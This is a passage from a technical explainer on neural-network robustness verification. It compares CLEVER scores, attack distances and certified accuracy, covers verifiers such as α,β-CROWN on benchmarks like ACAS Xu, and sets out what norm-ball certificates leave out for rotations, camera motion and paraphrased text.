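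The original CLEVER results are less encouraging when one compares the networks in pairs. The untargeted averages cover four MNIST and four CIFAR-10 networks in two norms, which gives 24 pairs with the same data set and norm. CLEVER and the stronger attack rank the two networks in the same order in 17 of these pairs, and chance would give about 12. The rankings match in all six comparisons among the three seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks. The attack distances are only upper bounds, so the attack's ranking may be the wrong one in some of the seven mismatches.

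In Jordan and Dimakis's tests, CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was too low on some networks and too high on others. Errors as large as those they found could make one network's score twice another's, even if both had the same true ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. Gradient masking can make the difference far larger. CLEVER is therefore best suited to rough comparisons between similar networks without masking, and a difference of less than a factor of two is weak evidence that one network is more robust.

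Attack distances can mislead, because a defence that makes the attack fail looks robust even if it isn't. Averages can mislead too. The "empirical robustness" measure in Nicolae and colleagues' library averages only over images on which the attack succeeds, so a network that resists the attack on most images can score lower than one that the attack fools on every image.

Certified accuracy from an incomplete verifier depends on how well that verifier suits the network. Maleki and colleagues point out that a network trained with one kind of bound can score poorly when a different verifier checks it. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend complete verification for comparing networks. Their verifier, BaVerLy, groups images that activate similar neurons and tries to prove each group robust at once. On average, this was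 2.3 times as fast as checking images one by one.

But timeouts can leave even this comparison undecided. Among the competition's CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255, the standard one has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wide one 60.3%. If every image on which α,β-CROWN timed out is robust, the true values would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wide network may be more robust.

### Finding inputs worth attacking

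A tester with limited time may want to attack the most vulnerable inputs first. CLEVER gives each input a score, and a low score suggests a small margin, a steep slope nearby or both. The published averages don't show whether the images with the lowest scores are the easiest to attack.

Computing the score can also take longer than the attack. To select images for the transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, or about 100,000 gradients per image. CLEVER's original settings need 512,000 gradients for each target class. A simpler way to order the inputs is to divide the margin by the norm of its gradient at the original input, which takes one gradient per rival class. For a linear network, this quotient is the exact distance. For other networks it is only a rough guide, but a poor ordering only wastes the tester's time.

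Certified bounds identify the inputs that attack testing can skip, since no attack within the radius can succeed on a certified input. For the AD-CERT network at a radius of 2/255, this excludes about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images.

When CROWN cannot certify an input, the point where its linear bound is lowest is a good candidate for an adversarial example. On the example network at radius 2, with lower slopes of 0, that point is the corner u = v = 2. The network outputs f = −2·16 + 20 = −12 there, so the corner is an adversarial example. On other networks the candidate may not be adversarial, but checking it takes only one run of the network.

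### Checking a small safety-critical controller

Complete verification works best on small networks with few inputs, and many controllers are like this. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check them in MATLAB. Since release R2026a, an add-on to Deep Learning Toolbox has provided access to α,β-CROWN.

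In the example, the verifier checks that a network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. This requirement covers a whole range of flight situations rather than a small ball around one of them. The verifier divides the range into smaller boxes, on which CROWN's bounds are tighter, until it can prove or disprove the requirement on each one. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for five inputs but 2³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, so image verifiers split on neurons instead.

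A proof covers every situation in the range, and a successful attack gives engineers a fault they can reproduce. The MathWorks example uses both methods, running PGD attacks with up to 10,000 restarts. A CLEVER score adds little here, because it covers only a ball around one situation and could miss a steep region that the verifier would find.

The example also rescales the weights of the first and last layers to match the competition's version of the networks. The rescaled network behaves the same as the original in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their outputs differ. Anyone who deploys the original would need to account for this.

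A correct response to each situation doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays safe over time, so some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include the vehicle's motion. One combines a controller for a simulated quadrotor with a small ReLU network that approximates how the quadrotor moves, and the verifier must prove that the controller is stable. The proof applies to the approximate motion, so its value for a real quadrotor depends on how accurate the approximation is.

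### What a norm-ball result leaves out

A robustness certificate applies only to the image it was computed for. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that researchers estimate a network's overall robustness from a test set, with no guarantee for inputs outside it. A user can instead run the verifier on each new input, since this doesn't require the correct label. With LipNeXt, that takes a single run of the network, whereas branch and bound may time out. The certificate then shows that small changes to the input won't change the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

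A certificate also covers only one norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at a 2-norm radius of 36/255. Under a max-norm attack of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, while a network trained with interval bounds for that norm kept 35.7%. The certificate did not cover this attack because a 2-norm ball of radius 36/255 contains a max-norm ball of radius only about 0.65/255.

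Rotating an image slightly or moving the camera can change many pixels by large amounts, so a small norm ball usually doesn't include such changes. Verifiers can sometimes handle them in other ways. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report connects a handwritten digit classifier to a second network that generates slanted versions of each digit. The verifier varies the second network's inputs instead of individual pixels, so the proof covers only the images that this network can generate. Another benchmark deals with camera movement by finding each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter.

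Text raises a similar problem, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can. The competition's sentence classifiers work on a list of 30 numbers that represents each sentence. The benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning and used the smallest box containing their representations. A verifier can prove that every point in the box gets the same class, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it.
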